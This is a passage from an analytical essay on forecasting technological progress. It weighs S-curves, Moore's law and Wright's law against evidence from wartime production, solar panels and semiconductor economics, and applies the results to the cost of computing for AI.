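| Steps and waits | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

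A forecast of no improvement did better than both the logistic and exponential models. Adding information such as a technology's age and the number of its rivals improved the exponential model to 0.30 and the step model to 0.13. Almost all the technologies improved far more slowly than Moore's law implies. Even magnetic storage, a favourite example of rapid progress, took 28 months to double.

Five years is a short test, and it favours a forecast of no change for products such as incandescent lamps, which went almost 20 years between improvements on average. Products also reach the market on particular dates, so a record of the best product will move in steps even if the research behind it advances smoothly. The result therefore doesn't rule out S-curves over longer periods, but it does show that fitting one is a poor way to forecast the next few years. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023),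 in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends and found that growth curves are still commonly used, though no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

A more serious problem for the idea of exhausted paradigms is that a plateau in a technology's performance may not be its ceiling. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated for many years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved greatly and regained the lead. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve during the stagnation would have concluded that gas discharge was mature. A successor can also overtake an older technology before the older one stalls. Sood and colleagues report that liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and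 took the lead for good in 2001.

Irregular progress affects the envelope less, because its long-run growth depends only on the spacing between generations and the ratio of their ceilings. Technologies that entered the market more recently improved faster, which supports acceleration. Part of this difference could be due to age, since percentage growth on an S-curve is highest at the start. The data can't test the economic account, because they include neither research spending nor the price to buyers.

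### Measures chosen afterwards and lines that ended

An envelope also depends on what its author measures. Gordon Moore remarked that his law had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper. If progress slows on one measure, someone who wants to show that the trend continues can usually find another that hasn't slowed. People also quote the law with different doubling times, 12 months and 18 months, which Sood and colleagues translate into a 1,000-fold and a 100-fold gain over ten years.

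Kurzweil recommends speed per dollar over transistor counts because it captures every kind of improvement in computing. This is a sensible choice, and much closer to what matters for training compute, but he made it knowing which measure had kept rising. His projections from 2000 onwards also assume the kind of calculation that simulated neural networks use, which he considers at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation.

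The technologies that people choose to plot are also a biased sample. The top speed of scheduled passenger aircraft rose from propellers to jets to the supersonic Concorde, then fell when Concorde retired in 2003. Engineers knew how to build supersonic airliners, but too few passengers would pay to fly on them. Few people draw envelopes for such cases, so a collection of well-known envelopes overstates how often a successor technology arrives. Famous computers are a biased sample too, because machines that gave poor value were less likely to become famous. Kurzweil could reply that his law works best for information technologies, but that would limit the evidence to a field already known for rapid progress.

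### One curve, many causes

Many combinations of improvement per generation and time between generations produce an envelope with the same slope. Growth of 58% a year could come from tenfold improvements every five years, hundredfold improvements every ten, or 2.5-fold improvements every two. Each combination could have several causes. Scientific discoveries might arrive at a steady average rate regardless of what firms spend. Growing sales might pay for increasingly expensive generations at regular intervals. Firms might also invest to keep up with a trend because they expect their competitors to do so, in which case belief in the trend, which industry roadmaps formalize, helps to cause it.

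A smooth envelope is compatible with all of these, so it isn't evidence for any one of them. Short interruptions don't help much to distinguish them either. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* treats even the Great Depression as a weak cycle around the economy's exponential growth, but a feedback loop that runs on cumulative production also smooths out slumps. Better evidence would come from cases where sales or research budgets stayed off trend for longer than one generation, with records of how long the next generation took.

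### Generations in computing for AI

Several kinds of progress overlap in AI hardware. The central processor (CPU) of an ordinary computer has a few powerful cores suited to varied tasks. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits neural networks. Specialised chips, and specialised units inside GPUs, do little except multiply tables of numbers. Designers have also reduced precision, the number of bits that represent each number, from 32 to 16, 8 and sometimes 4. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second.

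The move from CPUs to GPUs fits an envelope curve because one technology replaced the other. Lower precision instead multiplies the gains from better chips. If better chips raise speed by 20% a year and lower precision doubles it every five years, speed grows by about 38% a year. When precision can fall no further, growth drops back to 20%. That limit is close, because going from 32 bits to one takes only five halvings, which would give at most about a 32-fold gain even if training still worked at one bit.

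A chip's measured speed depends heavily on which operations are counted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, can perform about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second with its general-purpose units. Its matrix units can perform about 330 trillion a second at 16 bits and 660 trillion at 8 bits. A chart that switches from the first measure to the last would therefore show an extra eightfold increase, or three doublings, that didn't come from better hardware.

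These steps support both accounts of timing. Kurzweil was right that engineers would find ways around the limits of shrinking transistors. He expected the next paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, but much of the gain for AI has come from parallel chips and more efficient arithmetic. GPUs exist because of video games, and gamers paid for many generations of them before AI developers became important customers, so this early growth came from outside AI's economic feedback loop. Matrix units came later, when demand from AI was already rising. The economic account predicts this order, although a few product launches are weak evidence.

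### Has price-performance accelerated since 1900?

Some admirers of Kurzweil's chart believe that computing per dollar is still accelerating. They argue that studies finding a doubling time of two or three years cover only one paradigm, the GPU, and that their results reflect its flattening S-curve rather than the long-run trend. This reasoning is sound, since a study of a short period can miss the shift to the next paradigm. They also claim that consumer graphics cards from 2023 lie on the century-long curve.

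His own formula, however, predicts about 10¹⁶ calculations a second per $1,000 for 2023. AMD's RX 7600, one of the cards that admirers cite, cost $270 and reaches 21.5 trillion operations a second at 32 bits. That is 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000, too low by a factor of about 130. Counting the 8-bit matrix operations of the $1,600 RTX 4090 reduces that factor to about 26, and adjusting for inflation would reduce it further by less than half. Between the formula's value for 2000 and the RX 7600, computing per dollar doubled about every 18 months on average, while the formula implies a doubling time of just over 12 months. The units aren't strictly comparable, but computing per dollar appears to have fallen well behind the accelerating curve.

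The formula implies a 260-fold improvement from 2023 to 2030. At the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI measures for recent chips, the improvement would be about 16-fold. A new paradigm could still close the gap, but a curve through past machines gives no reason to expect one by a particular date.

### A forecast of saturation after 2035

Jin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by adding up logistic curves. They count notable AI systems since 1950 and fit three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They expect the present wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They also fit a logistic curve to the average transistor count of new GPUs from 1982 to 2022 and project that it will approach saturation after 2035.

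The three-wave curve explains 99.96% of the variation in the data. But a close fit is easier to get with ten adjustable parameters and a cumulative count, which can never fall. A rival formula, best known from the study of financial bubbles, explains 99.95%. Jin and colleagues compare the models on the same data they used to fit them, so the comparison doesn't show which would forecast better.

The GPU forecast is even weaker. It uses a single logistic curve, which always levels off, so the data determine only when that happens. Elsewhere the paper argues that a new generation starts a new curve when the old one levels off, but its GPU projection doesn't include a successor. An average over new GPUs also mixes cheap consumer cards with the expensive chips developers use for training, and manufacturers can raise the count per product by joining several pieces of silicon in one package.

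A real ceiling on transistors per chip would remove one source of cheaper computation. Training compute could still grow as long as developers could pay for more chips and manufacturers could supply them. The logistic equation doesn't include developers' budgets or chip supply.

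## Statistical and wartime evidence on what lowers cost

If production lowers cost, a forecaster who knows how much an industry has made should predict its costs better than one who knows only the date. When researchers compared the two approaches on dozens of products, knowing production helped very little. Production could still matter, because in most of the data it grew so steadily that the date carries almost the same information. Separating the effects of production and time requires a case where output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. The best-studied case is American arms production in the Second World War.

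### Two forecasting contests

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar power, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting each rule only to data available by some past year and comparing its predictions with later costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year and measured errors on a log scale, so that a forecast of twice the true cost counts as heavily as a forecast of half.

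| Rule | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall, by a small margin |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | The date | Slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production | Worse over long periods |
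| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and the date | Dropped for erratic forecasts |

The statistical evidence for rejecting Moore's law in favour of Wright's was only borderline. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between the forecasting rules, so the choice of technology matters far more than the choice of rule.

The forecast errors were large. The square root of the log error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error is thus a factor of 2 after 11 years and more than 5 after 21.

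The Nordhaus rule allows both production and time to lower cost, which makes it the most realistic of the six, and it fitted past data well. But the data contained too little information to separate the two effects, so small chance variations in the early years made its later forecasts wildly inaccurate.

Lafond and colleagues ran a second comparison with a different statistical model. They built on *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift and tested it on 53 technologies. In such a model, cost falls at some average rate, but each year's deviation from that rate permanently shifts later costs, so forecasts start from the latest observed cost instead of a fitted line. Lafond and colleagues added production data, which reduced the set to 51 technologies. In most of their tests, they estimated the trend from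 only six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead.

The errors of the two laws were highly correlated, usually falling in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, most visibly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Lafond and colleagues also gave it an advantage by basing its forecasts on true future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

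### How much knowing production helps

The random-walk model makes it possible to calculate how large the errors should be. For Moore's law, the expected squared error on the log scale is

K²(T + T²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, T is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. T stands for the surprises still to come. T²/m comes from having estimated the average rate of decline imperfectly. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, these terms are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend.

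Wright's law can reduce the second term if past growth in cumulative production varied enough to show how cost responds to it. For transistors, growth varied so little that the term falls only from 20 to about 19. The next table applies the formulas to technologies in the dataset, assuming each year's surprise is independent and production keeps growing at its past average rate. An error factor of 2 means the forecast is typically twice or half the true cost.

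| Technology | Ten-year error factor, Moore | Ten-year error factor, Wright |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| DRAM memory | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Hard disks | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Solar modules | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The DRAM errors look less large beside the average ten-year fall in DRAM cost, which was more than 80-fold. But the difference between 8.1 and 7.8 is far too small to show what caused the decline.

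Cumulative production grows much more smoothly than output. If output grows by an average of 10% a year, with typical swings of 10 percentage points around that rate, Lafond and colleagues' approximation implies that the growth rate of cumulative production typically swings by only about 2 points.

The fitted learning rate can therefore be little more than the ratio of two trends. Milk is an extreme case in the dataset. Its progress is measured by performance instead of cost, and performance improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only about 0.7%. Fitting Wright's law to these numbers gives a learning rate of 83%, which is not a credible measure of how dairy farmers learn.

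The choice of data also makes a difference harder to find. Nagy and colleagues note that yearly production rarely fell much in their database, and Lafond and colleagues used only technologies whose production had grown. Many of the series came from published experience curves. Other researchers' results conflict. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier study by Stephan Alberth, which found that Wright's law did vastly better than a time trend. They also cite a later study by Christopher Magee and others, which found that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, didn't grow exponentially.

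Tsai and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

### A learning rate of 37% without learning

William Nordhaus raises a more basic objection to learning curves than the lack of a clear winner. His model shows that an industry can appear to have a high learning rate even if it learns nothing. Suppose cost falls by 10% a year for outside reasons, such as better materials from other industries. If the elasticity of demand is 1, the lower price raises purchases by 10% a year, and rising incomes add another 5%. Output then grows by 15% a year, and cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate.

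A plot of cost against cumulative production will show cost falling by 10% whenever production rises by 15%. The slope is 10/15, or about 0.67, so each doubling of production appears to lower cost by 37%, even though the true learning rate is zero.

The general formula, which *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* restates from Nordhaus's model, is

measured exponent = (a + bd)/(ae + d)

where a is the yearly fall in cost from outside causes, b the true experience exponent, d the growth of demand from other causes, and e the elasticity of demand. If a is zero, the measured exponent equals b and the ordinary learning curve is right. Otherwise it depends on the buyers as well as the factory. With no learning and the other numbers unchanged, an elasticity of 0.5 would give an apparent learning rate of 50%, and an elasticity of 3 would give one of 18%. The latter is close to the 20% that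 so many studies report, so an ordinary-looking learning rate is no protection against the error.

Including both the date and cumulative production in the regression can separate their effects only if cumulative production grows at an uneven rate. Suppose a product's cost falls by 1% a month regardless of output, plus 0.2% for every 1% rise in cumulative production. Cost then falls by 5% in a month when cumulative production rises by 20%, and by 2% in a month when it rises by 5%. The extra 15 percentage points of production growth lowered cost by an extra 3 points, or 0.2 points each, which leaves 1% a month for time. If cumulative production instead rose by 10% every month, cost would fall by 3% every month, and the data would fit pure learning, pure time or any mixture.

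Real data on growing industries resemble the second case. When researchers in energy economics added a time trend to experience curves, the estimated effect of experience sometimes fell sharply. In Nordhaus's tests, some coefficients changed more than tenfold.

### Orders that didn't depend on price

The war solved both problems. The US armed forces bought according to what the fighting required, so cheaper tanks didn't cause the rise in tank orders. An official review in 1943 noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price had been one of the criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the War Production Board's list of March 1942 left it out and put speed of delivery first. Defence spending grew almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942.

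Ford began building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September. Production had dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. Yet labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout, roughly in a straight line against cumulative production on a log scale. If the savings had come from running a large factory at full speed, they should have disappeared when the factory slowed down.

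François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer assembled three datasets to see whether this was typical. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and Ford's wartime products. A broader one, built partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives, gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products. The third contains ten indices of War Department contract prices. They also estimated how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war, since a factory that had already built thousands of trucks had to build thousands more to double its experience.

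For the labour and contract data, they regressed the monthly change in log cost on the monthly growth of cumulative production, with a constant to capture cost changes that happened regardless of production. For the 523 products, which had only two observations each, they compared products whose output had grown by different amounts. They then calculated the share of the total monthly fall in cost that was due to the constant.

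| Data | Average fall per month | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The shares average about a half, which is the basis for the study's conclusion that experience and time contributed roughly equally. The 2022 journal version of *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* also uses the phrase "roughly similar proportions". Monthly output made almost no difference once the regressions included experience and time, so economies of scale explain little here.

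Experience clearly mattered, but "half" is a very rough estimate. In the labour data, comparing levels of cost instead of monthly changes leaves a time trend of only about 0.4% a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and attributes nearly all of the fall in cost to experience. The contract prices suggest a smaller role for experience. The regression leaves out the Quartermaster service, which bought clothing and other common goods and whose prices rose. If each remaining service is allowed its own time trend, the effect of experience vanishes, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original one. Changing the assumptions about pre-war production often raises the share due to time, but within plausible limits it stays below about 70%.

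### What a war economy can show

The wartime evidence is strongest on the direction of causation. Military orders raised production, and cost then fell faster than time alone would explain. Nordhaus's example, in which all the apparent learning comes from buyers responding to price, can't account for this faster fall.

The wartime evidence is much weaker on what the time trend represents. In the labour data, the trend is a fall of about 23% a year, far faster than ordinary technical progress from outside an industry. Factories were receiving new machinery throughout the war, and managers could copy methods from other plants. If such improvements arrived at a steady pace across products, a regression attributes them to time, even though the government's orders paid for many of them. The "exogenous" half could therefore include a good deal of progress that wouldn't have happened without that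 demand.

The half attributed to experience is just as hard to interpret, because Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly research budgets for individual products and so couldn't separate practice on the factory floor from research that grew alongside production. Earlier work on Liberty cargo ships found that researchers had credited learning with gains that came mostly from more machinery. A study of the B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car. The B-17 result doesn't hold in general across the larger dataset, but products clearly differ.

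Two other features of the war limit how far its evidence applies to peacetime. Many contracts reimbursed producers for their demonstrated costs, which gave them little reason to save money except the hope of more orders. The factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing's own plant built 6,981 B-17s, and the company froze the basic design after the first 134. A learning rate measured on one repeated design may be a poor guide to costs in an industry that replaces its product every year or two.

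Because wartime orders didn't depend on price, the data can show that production lowers cost but not how much extra demand a lower cost would have created, so they cover only part of the feedback loop.

### Solar panels and the engineering causes

Solar panels come closer to a complete loop. Governments subsidised them for environmental reasons and to build an industry, so part of the demand came from policy. But this is a less clean experiment than the war, because a subsidy that pays a fixed amount per unit of electricity attracts more buyers when panels become cheaper. This brings back the reverse causation that military orders had removed.

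The long price record doesn't settle the matter either. In the 41 years of data that Lafond and colleagues used, the price of solar modules fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production grew by about 37%. When they projected both trends forward, they got almost exactly the same future price from Moore's law as from Wright's, although subsidies would speed up the decline only under Wright's law.

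Engineers can also approach the question by breaking the cost into parts. A solar panel's cost per watt is its cost per square metre divided by the watts each square metre produces. If a square metre first costs $300 and produces 100 watts, and later costs $150 and produces 150 watts, the cost falls from $3 to $1 per watt. On a log scale, the lower cost per square metre accounts for 63% of that fall and the higher efficiency for 37%. Engineers can then split the cost per square metre further, into the price of silicon, the amount used, the share of faulty panels and so on.

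In the best-known decomposition of this kind, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) studied solar modules from 1980 to 2012. They matched each engineering change to a broader mechanism and found that public and private research and development contributed most to the fall in cost over the whole period. Economies of scale became much more important after 2001. Learning by doing, in the narrow sense of improving at a task by repeating it, contributed less than either.

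This result is compatible with a strong economic feedback loop, even though it seems to count against Wright's law. A company builds a bigger factory because it expects to sell more panels, and it pays for research partly out of past sales. The demand that subsidies created could therefore lower cost even if factory workers learned little. The same decomposition would have a different interpretation if a government had funded all the research regardless of sales. Distinguishing these cases requires tracing the funding as well as the technical changes.

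Nagy and colleagues observed that solar costs rose for some years because materials became more expensive. Neither law can produce such a rise, because one has costs falling with time and the other with cumulative production, and both of these only increase.

### Improvement before the first sale

Wright's law has particular trouble explaining progress in technologies that nobody sells yet. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved significantly while commercial production was zero. They attribute the progress to deliberate research and identify three mechanisms: creating new materials, changing production processes, and making features smaller. Funk's later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, credits new materials with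 most of the rapid improvements.

These cases show that progress doesn't require commercial production. They can't establish how often progress happens without it, because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved. There might be many more laboratory projects that made no progress.

They also support an exogenous trend less than they seem to, because companies usually pay for research in the hope of later sales. To separate expected demand from a time trend, an experiment would need research budgets that changed for reasons unrelated to expected sales, for instance because a government cancelled a programme.

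Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied one large chemical producer and found that the link between production and falling cost was strongest for products that had their own research projects. High output made such research worthwhile, because a saving of a cent per kilogram is worth more on a million kilograms than on a thousand. Their data would fit an experience curve, even though experience itself explained little of the fall in cost.

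### What follows for computing

The causes of falling costs are hardest to separate in computing, where the trends are steep and steady. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost of transistors fell at a continuously compounded rate of about 50% a year, while cumulative production grew at 58%. Under Wright's law, these rates imply a learning rate of about 44%. But Nordhaus's model produces the same figures with no learning if the elasticity of demand is 1 and other causes raise demand by 8% a year. Neither assumption is far-fetched. A good fit between chip costs and chip output is therefore very weak evidence for feedback, and studies of chip making need another way to identify learning.

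A successful forecast from the date alone has the same problem. Tsai and colleagues describe a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The counts for 2014 to 2018 all fell within the predicted range. This supports using the trend to forecast, but the test used no production data, so it can't show whether the trend would have survived a collapse in chip sales.

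Which explanation is right would matter a great deal if chip production left its current path. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year for recent AI chips. If the growth rate of cumulative chip production halved, computation per dollar would still grow 1.49-fold a year under an exogenous trend, or 7.3-fold over five years. Under a pure Wright's law, it would grow about 1.22-fold a year, or 2.7-fold over five years. If experience and time had each caused half of the earlier progress, as in the wartime average, it would grow about 1.35-fold a year, or 4.5-fold over five years.

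The middle figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because wartime factories repeated fixed designs, whereas chipmakers keep introducing new ones. Funk and Magee found that shrinking features is one way technologies improve without any commercial production, so research probably accounts for more of the progress in chips than it did in armoured cars. Whether this makes the trend independent of demand depends on who pays for the research and whether they would continue if sales were disappointing.

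## What the history of semiconductors shows

Moore's law is the best-documented case of steady technological progress. Gordon Moore presented it as an argument about cost, though people often cite it as the model of a trend driven by time. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but a single defect ruins the whole chip, so complex chips fail more often.

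Suppose each attempt at a chip costs $10 and every added component lowers the chance of a working chip by 2%. Each component then costs about $1.22 on a 10-component chip, 55 cents on a 50-component chip and $2.84 on a 200-component chip. If better manufacturing reduces the 2% to 1%, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 100 components, at 27 cents each. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest on a chip with 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He thought manufacturers could achieve this with existing methods if the engineering effort was worth paying for.

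Moore's second paper on the subject, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but the count had grown about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as leaving less unused space between components. The newest memory chips had hardly any unused space left, and he expected cleverness to add no more than another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980.

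Twenty years later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) compared this forecast with what had happened. Growth had slowed immediately instead of in 1980, because the memory chips he had counted on never reached the market. After that, it closely followed the combined trend of larger chips and finer lines, which implies a doubling about every 21 months. Extending the old trend from 1975 would have predicted a thousandfold increase over the next decade, whereas doubling every 21 months gives about 50-fold. Moore did better by asking which sources of growth could continue, but he still assumed that each remaining source would follow its own exponential trend, and they largely did.

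### Sales, research and the price of a plant

For the economic loop to work, cheaper chips must bring in enough money to pay for the next generation. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that semiconductor manufacturing grew from 0.13% of US GDP in 1975 to 0.70% in 1995. Over roughly the same period, the price of memory chips and processors of a given quality fell about 30% a year. The industry's output in current dollars grew about 17% a year, so the quality-adjusted quantity of chips must have grown about 67% a year. If lower prices caused all of this growth, the elasticity of demand was about 1.45.

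The true elasticity was probably lower, because other things also raised demand. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* lists the products that kept the industry growing each time it ran into limits: first digital clocks and calculators, then minicomputers and mainframes, the IBM PC in the mid-1980s and the internet in the mid-1990s. People outside the chip industry invented many of these uses, so the demand they created counts as outside growth, although cheap chips helped make them possible.

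The industry needed the money because its equipment became more expensive very quickly. When Intel started in 1968, a typical production machine cost about $12,000. In 1995, Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines processed about as many wafers an hour as the old ones, though each wafer had 16 times the area. Under Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. This is only a loose rule, since plants under construction in 1995 cost about $2 billion and a new plant in 2015 cost about $14 billion, not the $64 billion that Rock's law would imply.

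Even so, Moore saw that capital costs were rising far faster than revenue. He calculated that if the industry kept growing at its old pace, it would make up 1% of world output by 2005 and 10% by 2025, which he considered absurd. He concluded that finance would control the rate of progress, as the feedback account predicts for an industry whose sales grow more slowly than the cost of each new generation.

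Hutcheson's *Moore's Law 101* reports a more precise version of the condition, in which Moore said that the industry's growth would not suffer as long as the cost per function fell by at least 30% with every doubling of transistors. A chip with twice as many transistors, each costing 70% as much, costs 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much, so manufacturing a given area of silicon can become up to 40% more expensive with each doubling without breaking the loop.

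### A timetable that suppliers shared

Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the equipment for them. A company that develops a finer lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on the wafer, can't sell many until other firms offer coatings and measuring tools that work at the same scale. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes the law as a shared target that let these firms work towards the same date without knowing each other's plans. In 1992, the American industry made the target explicit in its first national technology roadmap, which set out which technologies future chips would need and by when.

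Flamm thinks expectations were already sustaining the pace before the roadmaps. Each firm kept to the schedule because it believed its competitors would, even if they would all have made more money by slowing down together. A firm that fell behind could lose market share. In the early 1980s, Japanese firms brought the 64-kilobit memory chip to market almost two years before most of their American rivals, and by 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for DRAM.

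This partly supports the common claim that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the yearly doubling began in 1959, before Moore predicted it, and he later said he doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast.

The industry also departed from the roadmaps, which allows a more direct test of whether they set the pace. The 1994 edition kept the customary three years between process generations, but the next generation arrived a year early. The 1997 edition adopted a two-year interval. The 1999 edition scheduled a return to three years, yet manufacturers introduced the following generation in 2001, again after only two. If the published dates had controlled the pace, manufacturers would have slowed down after the 1999 edition. The dates seem to have worked as deadlines that every firm had to meet and could gain by beating. Flamm also mentions growing competition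 from Korea and Taiwan as a possible cause of the acceleration.

Flamm calculates how much a faster timetable could have lowered costs. Each process generation made features about 30% narrower, so a component took up half the area. If processing a given area of silicon costs the same as before, the cost per component halves. Better design shrank memory chips by roughly another 30%, which lowers the cost to 35% of its old level.

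| Case | Yearly fall per component |
|---|---|
| Calculated: new process every three years | 21% |
| Calculated: the same, with better design | 30% |
| Calculated: new process every two years | 29% |
| Calculated: the same, with better design | 41% |
| Measured prices, 1974–95 | about 30% |
| Measured prices, late 1990s | over 60% |

The move from a three-year to a two-year cycle accounts for only about a third of the acceleration in the late 1990s, measured on a log scale. Flamm attributes much of the rest to temporary causes, such as swings in demand and stronger competition.

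Prices had fallen at different rates before. The quality-adjusted price of DRAM fell by 40% a year between 1975 and 1985, 20% a year between 1985 and 1994, and 64% a year between 1995 and 1998. A fixed time trend doesn't produce such changes. But prices include profit margins, so they are a noisy measure of changes in technology and costs.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining this rate took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or growth per researcher. It found that the doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins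 fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study.

This is evidence against a trend that runs by itself. How much growth would have slowed without the extra researchers depends on why the work became harder. If it became harder with the date alone, the workforce of the early 1970s would by the end have produced an eighteenth of the actual growth, or about 2% a year. More plausibly, it becomes harder as chips become more advanced. A simple equation that fits the figures is

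growth rate = constant × researchers × density^(−0.2)

With a constant number of researchers, density would then have been growing at about 9% a year after 43 years, instead of 41%. Over the whole period, it would have increased by a factor of about 1,000, compared with nearly 3 million if it had doubled every two years.

Research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so a defender of the fixed trend could argue that the rate may not depend on effort. Competing firms duplicate each other's work, and some of the extra researchers may have contributed little. But the argument requires almost all of them to have been unnecessary for more than forty years, in an industry where firms had strong reasons to control costs. It's hard to rule out completely because effort kept rising. A decisive test would need a long period in which the whole industry cut its research.

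Even if the researchers were necessary, their number doesn't show that demand was the cause, because governments could have paid them. Japan's government covered 40% of the cost of a joint research programme in the late 1970s, and the US Defense Department later paid half the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium. But SEMATECH's budget was small compared with the American industry's value added, which was about $11 billion in 1985, so sales probably paid for most of the research.

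### Learning in memory chips

Costs also fall while a chip is in production, mainly because the yield (the share of chips that work) rises. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured this in quarterly data from individual firms for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. The average learning rate was 20%. A firm learned three times as much from each additional chip it made as from each one a rival made, whether or not the rival was in the same country. On these figures, a firm with a tenth of world output would get three-quarters of its learning from other firms, because they make nine times as many chips. The feedback therefore runs largely through the whole industry, and no producer receives the full benefit of its own output.

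With a 20% learning rate and an elasticity of 1.45, the loop strength is just under 0.5, far too weak to sustain exponential growth alone. Learning in production also explains only part of the fall in costs. At that learning rate, the growth in transistor production that Lafond and colleagues recorded would have lowered cost by about 19% a year, but it actually fell by about 50% a year (both rates continuously compounded). Most of the rest must have come from better processes and designs, so the strength of the loop depends mainly on whether sales paid for those improvements.

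Even this share may be too high, because firms don't carry all of their learning from one process to the next. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some knowledge is specific to the factory that developed a process, and firms lose it when they move the process to another factory. The same study attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields rather than to production volume itself. If so, extra output lowers costs only to the extent that it gives engineers more to study or more reason to improve yields.

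Other studies of memory chips generally find learning too, but their estimates of its size differ. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that makers of EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, learned mainly from their own production and carried much of that learning from one generation of chips to the next. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects in DRAM after accounting for firms that make several products at once, and larger effects early in a product's life than later. Memory chips repeat one simple cell many times, so these rates may not apply to the processors that AI developers buy. More recent model estimates by Goldberg and Juhász also show learning at the level of individual products, with substantial spillovers between countries.

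### Supply ahead of demand

Tuomi rejects the claims that chips followed a single law and that users' needs drove their progress. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months within the Pentium families of the 1990s. If counts had doubled every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million. Doubling every two years gives a figure within about 10 million of the actual count.

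Tuomi also questions Moore's 1975 decomposition. Moore's chart showed the last memory chip with about 32,000 components, but his calculation used 64,000. With the lower number, cleverness would have contributed a factor of about 50 instead of 100. The main conclusion still holds, because cleverness would remain the largest of the three sources.

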